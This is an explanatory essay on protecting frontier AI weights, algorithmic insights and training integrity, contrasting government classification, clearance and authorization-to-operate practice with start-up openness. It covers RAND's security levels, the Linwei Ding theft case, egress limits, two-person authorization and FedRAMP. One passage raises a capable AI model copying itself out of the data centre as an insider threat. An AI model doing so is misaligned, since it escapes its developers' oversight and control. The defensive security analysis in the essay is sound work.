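# Government security practice and Silicon Valley development culture in the protection of AI systems

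## What each side means by security

Defence and intelligence organisations restrict information by default, approve systems before anyone uses them and investigate people before trusting them. Technology companies that began as start-ups share information freely among their staff, release software quickly and fix its faults afterwards. These two approaches to security developed separately, but both now influence frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier developers have the habits of the software industry but hold assets that foreign intelligence services want.

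Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer asks to use a new profiler written by another company. The profiler measures which steps of a model's computation waste time, and its results could help make the model noticeably cheaper to run. But it has to run on the machines that hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a flaw or hidden function in it could give an outsider a way to copy the weights.

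### The assets

Most discussion of AI security starts with the weights, because a single theft yields so much. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group on AI security, pointed out that the thief also escapes the developer's supervision and can strip out the safety training. The defender's one advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and a file that large is hard to move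 unnoticed.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, have no such bulk, and some fit into a few lines of code or a remark at a party. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned the method before its publication would have gained no working model, but could have improved every model it trained from then on if it had the necessary chips, data and engineers. A thief without those resources might have to sell the secret to somebody who had them.

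Source code implements many of these insights, and an intruder can also use it to learn how the company's systems fit together. Unreleased models also consist of weights, but the developer may not have finished testing them or building their safeguards.

The last asset is the integrity of training, meaning that nobody has secretly altered the data or the model. Thiergart argued that sabotage could matter even between rivals of equal ability, who have little to steal from each other. A saboteur might cause only a gradual loss of performance, and the developer might use months of computing time before suspecting anything. She also wanted companies to treat AI models as possible insider threats, since a capable system might try to copy itself out of the data centre.

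### RAND's security levels

The protection an AI system needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 report therefore defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the resources of the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
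| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

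RAND words its definitions more cautiously at the higher security levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations at that level, while RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system at its own level. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred SL4-level operations a year, but they reserve SL5-level operations for a handful of targets.

The RAND report lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, ranging from exploiting outdated software to bribery, reading a computer's stray electromagnetic emissions, and armed break-in. RAND found real-world evidence for the great majority of them. Many are independent of one another, so hardening software does nothing to stop an employee from taking a bribe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack on algorithmic insights. Some of these, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing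 a researcher into conversation, hardly matter for a terabyte-sized file.

The rules for the engineer's profiler differ at each level. At SL1, somebody checks that the tool has a good reputation and does little else. At SL3, any code that touches the weights should contain as little outside code as possible, and that outside code should be well established, which already counts against a new product from another company. An SL4 machine runs only programs on an approved list. At SL5, software comes from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable supplier, and security outranks keeping the service running, so staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. The two traditions therefore disagree partly about which level a company is at.

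The scale measures protection against theft, so a high level does not assure protection against sabotage. It also relies on expert judgement from interviews with 32 people, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. In May 2025, Thiergart put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well below, but this was an informal impression and is now dated. Others have still adopted RAND's terms, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its target from RAND's top level.

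A company can protect different assets at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

### The government tradition

Government practice grew out of the protection of official secrets. In the United States, Franklin Roosevelt signed the first executive order on classification in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and later presidents have rewritten the rules with new orders. The wartime atomic bomb project took secrecy much further. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico town built for the project in 1943, the authorities separated working groups, monitored contact with the outside world and required people to report meetings with anyone outside their usual circle. *Can the US Prevent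 AGI from Being Stolen?*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article on what a similar project for AI would involve, describes these measures.

Under President Clinton's 1995 order, *Access to Classified Information*, employees may see classified information only if an official has found them eligible after an investigation and they have a need-to-know, meaning that a current task requires the information. Rank alone does not establish a need-to-know. The order also makes the head of each agency responsible for an effective programme of control, so a senior official is accountable when the system fails. The IT Law Wiki lists two further restrictions, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a ban on taking material off the agency's premises without permission.

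Officials refuse access to secrets by default, but on paper they are not meant to classify information by default. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out the uniform system for classifying information, requires an authorised official who can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified. Practice has been less restrained. In 1997, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy recalled Senator John Kerry's estimate that, of thousands of pages his committee had examined, a couple of hundred at most still deserved classification. The commission judged that the government could not protect its secrets unless it had fewer of them.

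Agencies applied the same thinking to computers. Before a system runs on a government network, a named official accepts the risk in writing, a step known as authorization to operate. The most sensitive decisions may require more than one signature. AI Frontiers reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) began to require two authorised people to sign after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents in 2013.

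All of this presupposes a patient enemy and a loss that nobody can undo.

### The start-up tradition

Start-up practice grew out of online software, where most losses can be undone. A company that runs a website on its own servers can change it for every user at once and withdraw a bad change within minutes. It therefore benefits from releasing small changes often, because each one is easy to test and engineers have little new code to search when something breaks. It also benefits from letting every engineer read all the code, because whoever notices a fault can then repair it. The company trusts a change once it has passed automatic tests, then a colleague's review, then a trial on a small share of users. It investigates the code but knows rather little about the person who wrote it.

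AI companies also took a habit of openness from universities, where researchers had long discussed their work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness, partly to attract staff and partly because they think it leads to discoveries, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The report relies heavily on five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI, who said that the company stored most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Three of them said that employees often modified internal tools, including the enclosed test environments for new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems.

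OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that OpenAI now reviews its internal tools regularly. The reply narrows the claim about shared code without contradicting it. It also suggests that the company has been moving away from the pure form of the Silicon Valley tradition, at least for its most valuable assets.

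Openness of this sort applies only inside the company. A start-up may tell a new employee a great deal in the first week and still fire someone for disclosing information to outsiders. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information.

### Five differences

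What divides the two sides can be put as five differences, and the profiler brings out each of them.

The plainest difference is in how each side treats an unanswered request. In an agency, an engineer may not run a tool until somebody with authority approves it, whereas in a young software company she may run it unless somebody objects, and often nobody knows that she has asked.

The two sides also differ in how long decisions take. The start-up engineer may have her results by Monday afternoon. Her counterpart in government has to wait for a review of the tool, and if she is new, she may first have to wait for a standard background check, which can last months or even years, according to AI Frontiers. Thiergart considered American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry to use. Competition makes the wait even harder to accept. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April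 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV.

Who bears the consequences of a mistake explains much about both habits. If a government official approves the profiler and the weights are stolen, the official can be blamed. If the official refuses, the model may be slower or more expensive, but nobody will trace that back to the decision. Refusal is therefore the safe choice for the official, whether or not it is the right one. Start-up engineers have the opposite incentive, because delay hurts their own team this week, while much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the company. RAND argues that letting each organisation set its own standard is reasonable when the organisation bears its own losses, but much less so when a failure affects society at large. Start-up habits also developed where a mistake meant an hour's outage.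 A company cannot recall a copied file the way it can withdraw a faulty release, and RAND counted at least one leading model that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

The agency and the start-up want different evidence that the profiler is safe. Before the profiler is used, the agency wants a written record of where it came from, who wrote it and which required controls surround it. The start-up wants to see it run. Testing is good at finding visible faults, but a profiler built for espionage would pass every performance test. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a month without visible problems is weak evidence of safety. Paperwork has a different weakness, since a fixed list of requirements can draw attention away from what a particular system needs. RAND's SL3 calls for both kinds of evidence: compliance with a federal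 security standard, and attacks by an elite outside team that has seen the design and the code.

The fifth difference is who may know about a failure. If the profiler did leak something, an agency would tell the few people who need to know, and the public might never hear of it. Many of RAND's national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A start-up would more likely write up the episode for all its engineers, often without naming a culprit, so that they can learn from it, but it would not necessarily be as open with outsiders. In 2023 an intruder took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI. According to NDTV, the company explained that the intruder had reached only message channels open to the whole company. Someone who assumes that nothing open to all staff is very secret would find this reassuring, but someone trained in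 need-to-know would ask why details of GPT-4 were in those channels.

These differences exist among security professionals as well as between engineers and officials. At a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025, some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community called them essential against a state attacker. In the argument over productivity, neither side denied that the strictest measures greatly reduce productivity or that they serve a real need. They disagreed about whether a given organisation's secrets justified the loss.

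Neither side is uniform, and the labels describe tendencies. A large technology company that has faced attacks for decades has security staff, internal controls and procedures that a young laboratory is still putting together. A military unit that writes software and updates it every few weeks may work more like a start-up than like an intelligence agency. Practice can also vary within a single organisation. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory doesn't require direct read access to the full weights, so the SL5 rules would apply only to small groups. An engineer could therefore work under government-style security on the machines that hold the weights and under start-up practices elsewhere in the same laboratory.

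## Who may see what inside the organisation

A laboratory that strictly guards its weights but leaves the rest of its work open needs a rule for who may see what. Agencies and software companies both say they restrict access, but an agency makes several separate decisions before showing anyone a secret, while a company often makes only one.

### Clearance, need-to-know, compartments and roles

A security clearance is the government's judgement, after an investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, such as Top Secret. It does not entitle the holder to see any particular secret.

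To read a classified document, a US government employee must have a need-to-know as well as a clearance. Under President Clinton's 1995 order, an authorised holder of the information decides whether her official task requires that specific information. Permission to read one document does not extend to the rest of the folder, and it is no longer justified once the task ends.

A compartment is a body of information that people may see only if an official has individually admitted them. A clearance alone does not give access, so two people with Top Secret clearances may work in different compartments and know nothing of each other's projects. American agencies use compartments mainly to protect intelligence sources and methods and some weapons programmes. When an agency admits someone, it briefs her on the compartment's rules, has her sign an agreement and adds her name to a list, so investigators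 know who had access if the information later leaks.

Most companies rely on role-based permissions rather than need-to-know. An administrator defines a role, such as "infrastructure engineer", and attaches a set of files and systems to it. Everyone who takes a job with that role receives access to the whole set. This keeps accountants out of the source code, for example, and it takes little work because nobody has to consider individual requests. Need-to-know would limit access to what a particular task requires, but administrators tend to give a role everything that anyone in the job might someday want, and the permissions last until the person changes jobs.

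Suppose the engineer with the profiler has a month to speed up one step of a training run. Her role might give her access to all the training code, the design documents for every chip and the results of every past experiment. Under need-to-know, whoever is responsible for the training code would give her access to only the code for that step, and only for the month. If the step belonged to an unreleased model with its own compartment, she could not begin until an official had admitted her to it, whatever her clearance.

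### Why researchers want open access

Many research start-ups make few distinctions by role and let nearly all technical staff see the same broad range of company code, documents and discussions. They do this partly to attract staff and encourage discoveries, and partly for practical reasons.

Need-to-know works best when somebody can say in advance what information a task requires, which is often impossible in research. For example, a researcher whose model suddenly learns badly may trace the fault to a colleague's change in how the company cleans its data, information she would never have thought to request. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that research teams often need broad access to training innovations to implement and improve them. RAND similarly observed in 2024 that researchers need the details of a model's architecture to improve it, and engineers need them to make it run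 efficiently.

Open access also helps a company avoid paying twice for the same failed experiment, which matters when a single large experiment can occupy expensive computers for weeks. None of these benefits requires everyone to see everything, though. A researcher may need to read the data-cleaning code but not the plans for an unrelated product.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees thought the company had become too open, according to the November 2026 Reuters investigation (also carried by The Indian Express) that described its shared code repository. The five people familiar with the matter said staff began raising concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

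The complaints covered documents as well as code. OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a workplace messaging system. The five people said this had worried employees, who thought a motivated outsider could find crucial information there. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after the intrusion that exposed details of GPT-4.

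OpenAI replied that it is among the most heavily targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states, and that it has restricted access to sensitive work. One of the five sources agreed about the restrictions. The sources are anonymous, and people who feel that their employer ignored them may remember its practices at their worst. Still, the two accounts differ mostly about how much sensitive material remained openly accessible and for how long. One person said that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, which suggests that the company saw a problem.

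Broad access has also become riskier, even where permissions have not changed. OpenAI's repository was so large, dense and complicated that it may once have deterred thieves, who would have struggled to find anything in it, but AI agents can now search that much material. Company documents present the same problem. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026, used a staff AI tool to look up executives' plans to visit Saudi Arabia. A staff search tool therefore needs to respect its user's permissions, but this offers little protection if those permissions cover almost everything.

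The more each employee can see, the more an outsider gains from taking over a single account. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

Anthropic has had a similar dispute. In late October Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity start-up, said it had gained access to Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included some business contact details and a set of basic user account records, which sounds much less serious. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduced a 3 November post in which OpenAI announced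 that Cathedral's researchers would help test OpenAI's defences in its next internal security sprint.

### Information tents

By July 2025, OpenAI had reduced the number of employees with access to sensitive information, such as new algorithms and products in development, and limited where they could discuss it. The company called this "information tenting", according to a Financial Times report relayed by Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. According to the same report, OpenAI had also installed fingerprint readers around its offices and adopted a "deny-by-default" rule for its computers, under which a connection to the outside internet needs approval.

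Deny-by-default reverses the start-up habit of allowing whatever nobody has objected to. If a computer can contact any address that no one has blocked, the security team has to anticipate every dangerous one. If the team instead lists the connections people need, forgetting one causes an inconvenience rather than leaving an opening for an attacker. The inconvenience falls on researchers, who often want to try a new tool or fetch new data, so the rule depends on somebody answering requests quickly.

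Membership in a tent, like membership in a government compartment, depends on the project. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа* reports, also at second hand, that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only selected and vetted employees could discuss the project, and only in some parts of the office. But joining a company's tent does not require a government clearance, and a member who talks does not face the criminal penalties that protect classified information, although she may lose her job and break trade-secret law.

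It is also unclear how far the tents restricted access to code as well as conversation. Limiting discussion of a project does little to keep it secret if most engineers can read its code. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories, but outsiders cannot tell how closely those repositories match the tents.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole AI secrets from the company despite its many ordinary controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google checked badges at its doors, logged file transfers, monitored certain kinds of data leaving its network, and restricted the trade secrets in the case to employees whose duties related to them. This account of Google's precautions consists of allegations by prosecutors, who had a reason to present them favourably because the law protects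 a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

Ding joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that made graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI companies use, run efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading it to a personal account, and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors told the court after the trial that he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets in the documents concerned chips, the machines that hold the chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile Ding was discussing a senior post at one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another.

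Google noticed a separate upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. On about 29 December Google learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his start-up. It then suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The first was by then 19 months old and the last nearly eight months old. Google had been recording the activity all along, but no alarm had gone off and nobody had checked the records.

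At the trial, Ding's lawyers disputed that Google had restricted access to the documents. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and that Google's system of confidentiality labels was incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The figure is the defence's and applies to "many" of the documents, so some may have had much tighter limits. Prosecutors instead stressed the documents' value. Their experts testified that the material would let Ding skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer, a process that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

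Need-to-know limits what a dishonest employee can take, but it cannot protect the documents his own job requires, so it would probably have stopped Ding only in part. He worked on GPU software, but several of the trade secrets concerned tensor processing units, the chips that Google designs itself. A colleague who had to approve each request might well have asked why he wanted the internal specifications of a different chip. He could still have read the GPU material, because he needed it for his work.

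A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*) and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

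The convictions mean the jury accepted Google's measures as reasonable. A company can therefore have full trade-secret protection with internal access rules far looser than a government agency's, so the law gives it little reason to adopt need-to-know.

### Controls on the weights

Ding's documents were useful to him because he could read them, but hardly anyone needs to read a file of weights. Staff use the weights all day by sending the model questions and receiving its answers. RAND therefore recommends copy-resistant interfaces, which are programs that stand between the user and the weights and pass on only the inputs and outputs. A researcher can run thousands of tests through such a program without being able to open the file.

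The simplest further control is to keep few copies of a model. Copies accumulate as teams test the model, move it between data centres and keep old versions in case they need them. Each copy needs the same protection as the original, so the developer has to know where they all are and delete those nobody uses.

Two-person authorization, which the NSA extended after Snowden's leaks, prevents anyone from reading or moving model weights alone. One employee makes a request and gives a reason. A second, who understands the work, approves or refuses it, and the system records both the request and the decision. This guards against carelessness as well as theft, since an engineer about to copy a model to the wrong place has to explain the plan to somebody first. The benefit disappears if the second person approves every request without reading it, which is a real danger when requests arrive all day.

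Isolation limits what can reach the machines that hold the weights. The developer separates these machines from the office network and the internet, allows traffic only through a few monitored channels, and lets the machines run only approved programs. A model in development can be almost completely isolated, but a commercial model has to answer customers at any hour. RAND identifies this need for constant online access as a difficult constraint on isolation.

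The remaining control is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the protected network in a given time. Because a model's weights are far larger than the text of its answers, the limit can leave room for the answers and still make the weights very slow to remove.

Anthropic announced a combination of these controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorization for access to weights, lists of approved programs for employees' computers, and an egress limit that Anthropic called preliminary. The company expected to lower the limit over time, until even an intruder who had broken into much of its network would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed.

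Anthropic said ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and states' untargeted operations. The standard excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, as well as sophisticated insiders, including employees who already had some access to the systems that process the weights. The number in the name can mislead, because RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, while ASL-3 as it stood in May 2025 excluded those best placed to steal a model. Two-person authorization still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls as a whole would be enough to stop them.

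### What an egress limit can and cannot hold

The time a file takes to leave under an egress limit is its size in bits (eight per byte) divided by the limit in bits per second. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, it leaves in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives the times for lower limits and smaller files. Its middle row estimates the plain text of the 14,000 pages in the Ding case, at 3,000 characters a page. The real files included diagrams and may have been larger.

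| Material | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| Text of 14,000 pages | 42 megabytes | 0.3 seconds | 34 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| A note describing a key technique | 10 kilobytes | Under 0.0001 seconds | 0.008 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

At the lowest limit, a thief would need three months of uninterrupted transfer to remove the weights, and proportionally longer for a larger model. That gives the security team time but does not stop the transfer. The most advanced intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, so the limit does little without an alarm for unusual traffic and somebody with the authority to cut the connection.

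The lowest limit would also be hard for a commercial service to work within. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words of English every second, enough for about 400 customers if each receives 50 words a second. A company with millions of users needs far more. It can apply the lowest limit to machines that serve only its own researchers, but for machines that serve the public, it has to accept a higher limit or divide the traffic among many separate groups of machines.

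The limit does not affect how researchers work together. A company could introduce it over a weekend, and its staff could still read each other's code, argue about results and write up their ideas for everyone.

The 10-kilobyte note is a few pages of text. To keep it on the network for the same 93 days, the company would have to limit outgoing traffic to one bit every 100 seconds, or about four letters an hour, and nobody could work on such a network. Even then, a researcher could memorise the idea and take it home. To protect the note, the company has to limit who learns its contents by restricting who reads which documents, who attends which meetings and what colleagues may tell each other at lunch.

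### RAND's levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each corresponding to the same class of attacker as the matching level for weights. The insight levels build on the weight levels because a thief who obtains a model's weights can learn something about the methods behind it. A developer therefore first protects the weights at a suitable level, then adds the measures for insights.

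| Level | Main measures | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and good industry practice, with some division of information from ISL2 | Minimal burden |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme, separated networks and checks on suppliers | Substantial, but probably workable within an ordinary company |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and compartmented buildings with shielding against stray signals, vetting to government standards, suppliers who each know only part of the work, and limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to reshape how the organisation works, and may require government help |

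The central principle is to divide information into compartments, which become stricter from ISL2 upwards. Compartments reduce the number of computers and documents that contain an insight, and the number of people who know all of it. That number of people cannot be zero, because somebody has to combine the improvements from every team into one training run, and the people who do so will know most of the recipe.

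The authors describe what each level would require and leave companies to decide which insights justify the expense. They suggest considering how complex an insight is, how many employees need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders could infer it from the finished product. A system of tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a trick that fits into a sentence, and an insight that many employees need is harder to confine than one that a small team can use alone. The authors do not assign particular controls to particular kinds of insight, because the same training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its inventors' memories, and securing one form does not protect the others.

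A company should also ask how long the secret will stay valuable. OpenAI's o1, the subject of the information tent, was its first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model and described its methods. How much DeepSeek's researchers learned from o1 is uncertain. But a tent can hide the general idea of such a product only until its release, even if the details of its training stay secret for longer.

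The framework is based on a literature review and the judgement of 20 experts, so the levels are informed estimates that nobody has yet tested against real thefts. The experts thought it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, to use human spying and to exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures. If they are right, even a company with modest ambitions should worry about what its researchers say at conferences and parties. Training staff to recognise when someone is fishing for information costs little and lets the laboratory stay mostly open. The buildings, personnel programmes and supplier checks required at the top two levels can take years to prepare, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any developer that might eventually need them to start planning now.

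## How a system gets permission to run or be released

Besides setting access rules for existing systems, an organization must decide when a new system may start running or be released to the public. In the US government, a named official makes this decision by signing an authorization to operate (ATO). In a start-up, an engineer may make it by pressing a button after the tests have passed.

### An authorization to operate, step by step

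The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2016), which writes the government's technical standards, divides the process into seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. Suppose a company wants to sell a federal agency an AI assistant that summarises case files. Preparation is mostly the agency's job. It must decide who is responsible for what and how much risk it will tolerate.

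The company and the agency then categorise the system by how much harm would result if somebody stole its information, altered it or made it unavailable. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets out three levels. The impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. An assistant that tells the public when an office opens might be rated low, while one that summarises criminal investigations would probably be rated high.

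The category determines a starting list of controls from NIST SP 800-53, the government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Examples include closing the accounts of departed staff, keeping logs, and locking the server room. The company and the agency adjust the list to suit the system, and the company puts the controls in place. The company describes the controls in a system security plan, which must explain how it meets each requirement or when it will.

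Assessors check the system against the plan by interviewing staff, inspecting settings and running tests. They nearly always find faults that the company can't fix immediately, so it lists them in a "plan of action and milestones", with a date for each repair.

An official reads the whole package and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the agency. Approval does not certify that the system is secure. An official may approve a system with known faults because the agency badly needs it, or reject a more secure one that the agency can do without. For as long as the system runs, the company scans for new weaknesses, keeps the list of faults up to date and asks for approval again before making a major change.

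Since 2011 the government has had a shared procedure, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), for approving cloud services, which run on the seller's machines and reach the agency over a network. Traditionally, one agency sponsors a service and reviews it in full. FedRAMP then checks the result and lists the service on a public website. Other agencies can reuse the review package, although each still approves the service for its own use.

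GAO asked six agencies and 13 providers what FedRAMP authorizations had cost them between 2020 and 2022, and most could only estimate. Nearly all the agencies' estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 for each service they sponsored. Eight providers reported between $300,000 and $3.7 million, averaging about $1.55 million, but some included different expenses. One provider's $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure.

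A frontier developer can afford any of these sums. The wait is a more serious obstacle, since an authorization took over a year on average in 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

### The start-up's release path

Suppose the same company also sells its assistant to the public, and an engineer wants to change how the assistant stores conversations. Her change goes through the usual automated tests and a colleague's review, and the company then gives the new version to 1% of users. If errors or complaints appear, the company rolls back the change by reinstalling the old version. Otherwise, it gives the new version to more users. The whole process can take one afternoon.

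A staged rollout is better at catching faults that occur often. If the assistant answers 10 million requests a day, a 1% trial covers 100,000 of them. A fault that spoils one request in a thousand will appear about 100 times on the first day, and somebody will notice, but one that shows a user a stranger's conversation once in a million requests will appear only about once in ten days. By then the company has probably released the new version to everyone, and the fault occurs about ten times a day. Rolling back prevents further exposures but can't undo those that have already happened.

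Many start-ups also pay for a SOC 2 report because business customers want to read one before they buy. An accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. The company largely chooses its own controls, so two companies with clean reports may protect their customers quite differently. These reports alone would give FedRAMP's reviewers little useful information. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that no participant in a 2025 pilot of a faster federal process was interested in reusing an existing assessment such as SOC 2.

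Nobody on this path has to write down which risks remain. The colleague who approves an engineer's code change may never have considered the system as a whole.

### Three meanings of documentation

Arguments about "documentation" often go wrong because the word covers three things. The first is a record of how a system is built, including which machines hold the weights and which programs can reach them. The second is evidence that the controls work, such as the results of an attempted break-in. The third is a named person's acceptance of the remaining risk.

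A company can have any of these without the others. An accurate network diagram shows where the security controls are but not whether they work, and passing a penetration test means less if nobody knows what else is connected to the network.

| Document | How the system is built | Evidence that controls work | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal authorization package | Security plan | Assessor's report | The official who signs |
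| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | Company's own description | Auditor's tests over several months | Nobody |
| System card | Some detail on the model, little on the machines around it | Mostly tests of the model's behaviour | Usually nobody by name |
| Published safety framework | Protections the company intends to have | Little | Sometimes the executives who decide, but without a signed list of faults |

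The last two are the documents that frontier developers publish. A system card accompanies a new model and reports how it performed in tests of ability and safety. Those tests are real evidence, but testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon does not show whether an intruder could copy its weights.

A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities would oblige the company to add protections. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay about models that companies use internally, says the details of those protections are vague or missing. It treats OpenAI's framework as an exception because it requires safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or is forecast to reach, its "Critical" level, even if the company never releases the model. The essay also credits Anthropic for including a partial inventory of its internal models and a description of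 some of its security controls in a February 2026 risk report. That report records how things are built, but an agency would also ask for an assessor's findings on whether the controls work.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026, voluntarily agreeing to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could provide the missing evidence, and the committee would at least be a recognisable owner of the risk, but the signatories can still choose what the public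 sees.

### Does authorization reward paperwork?

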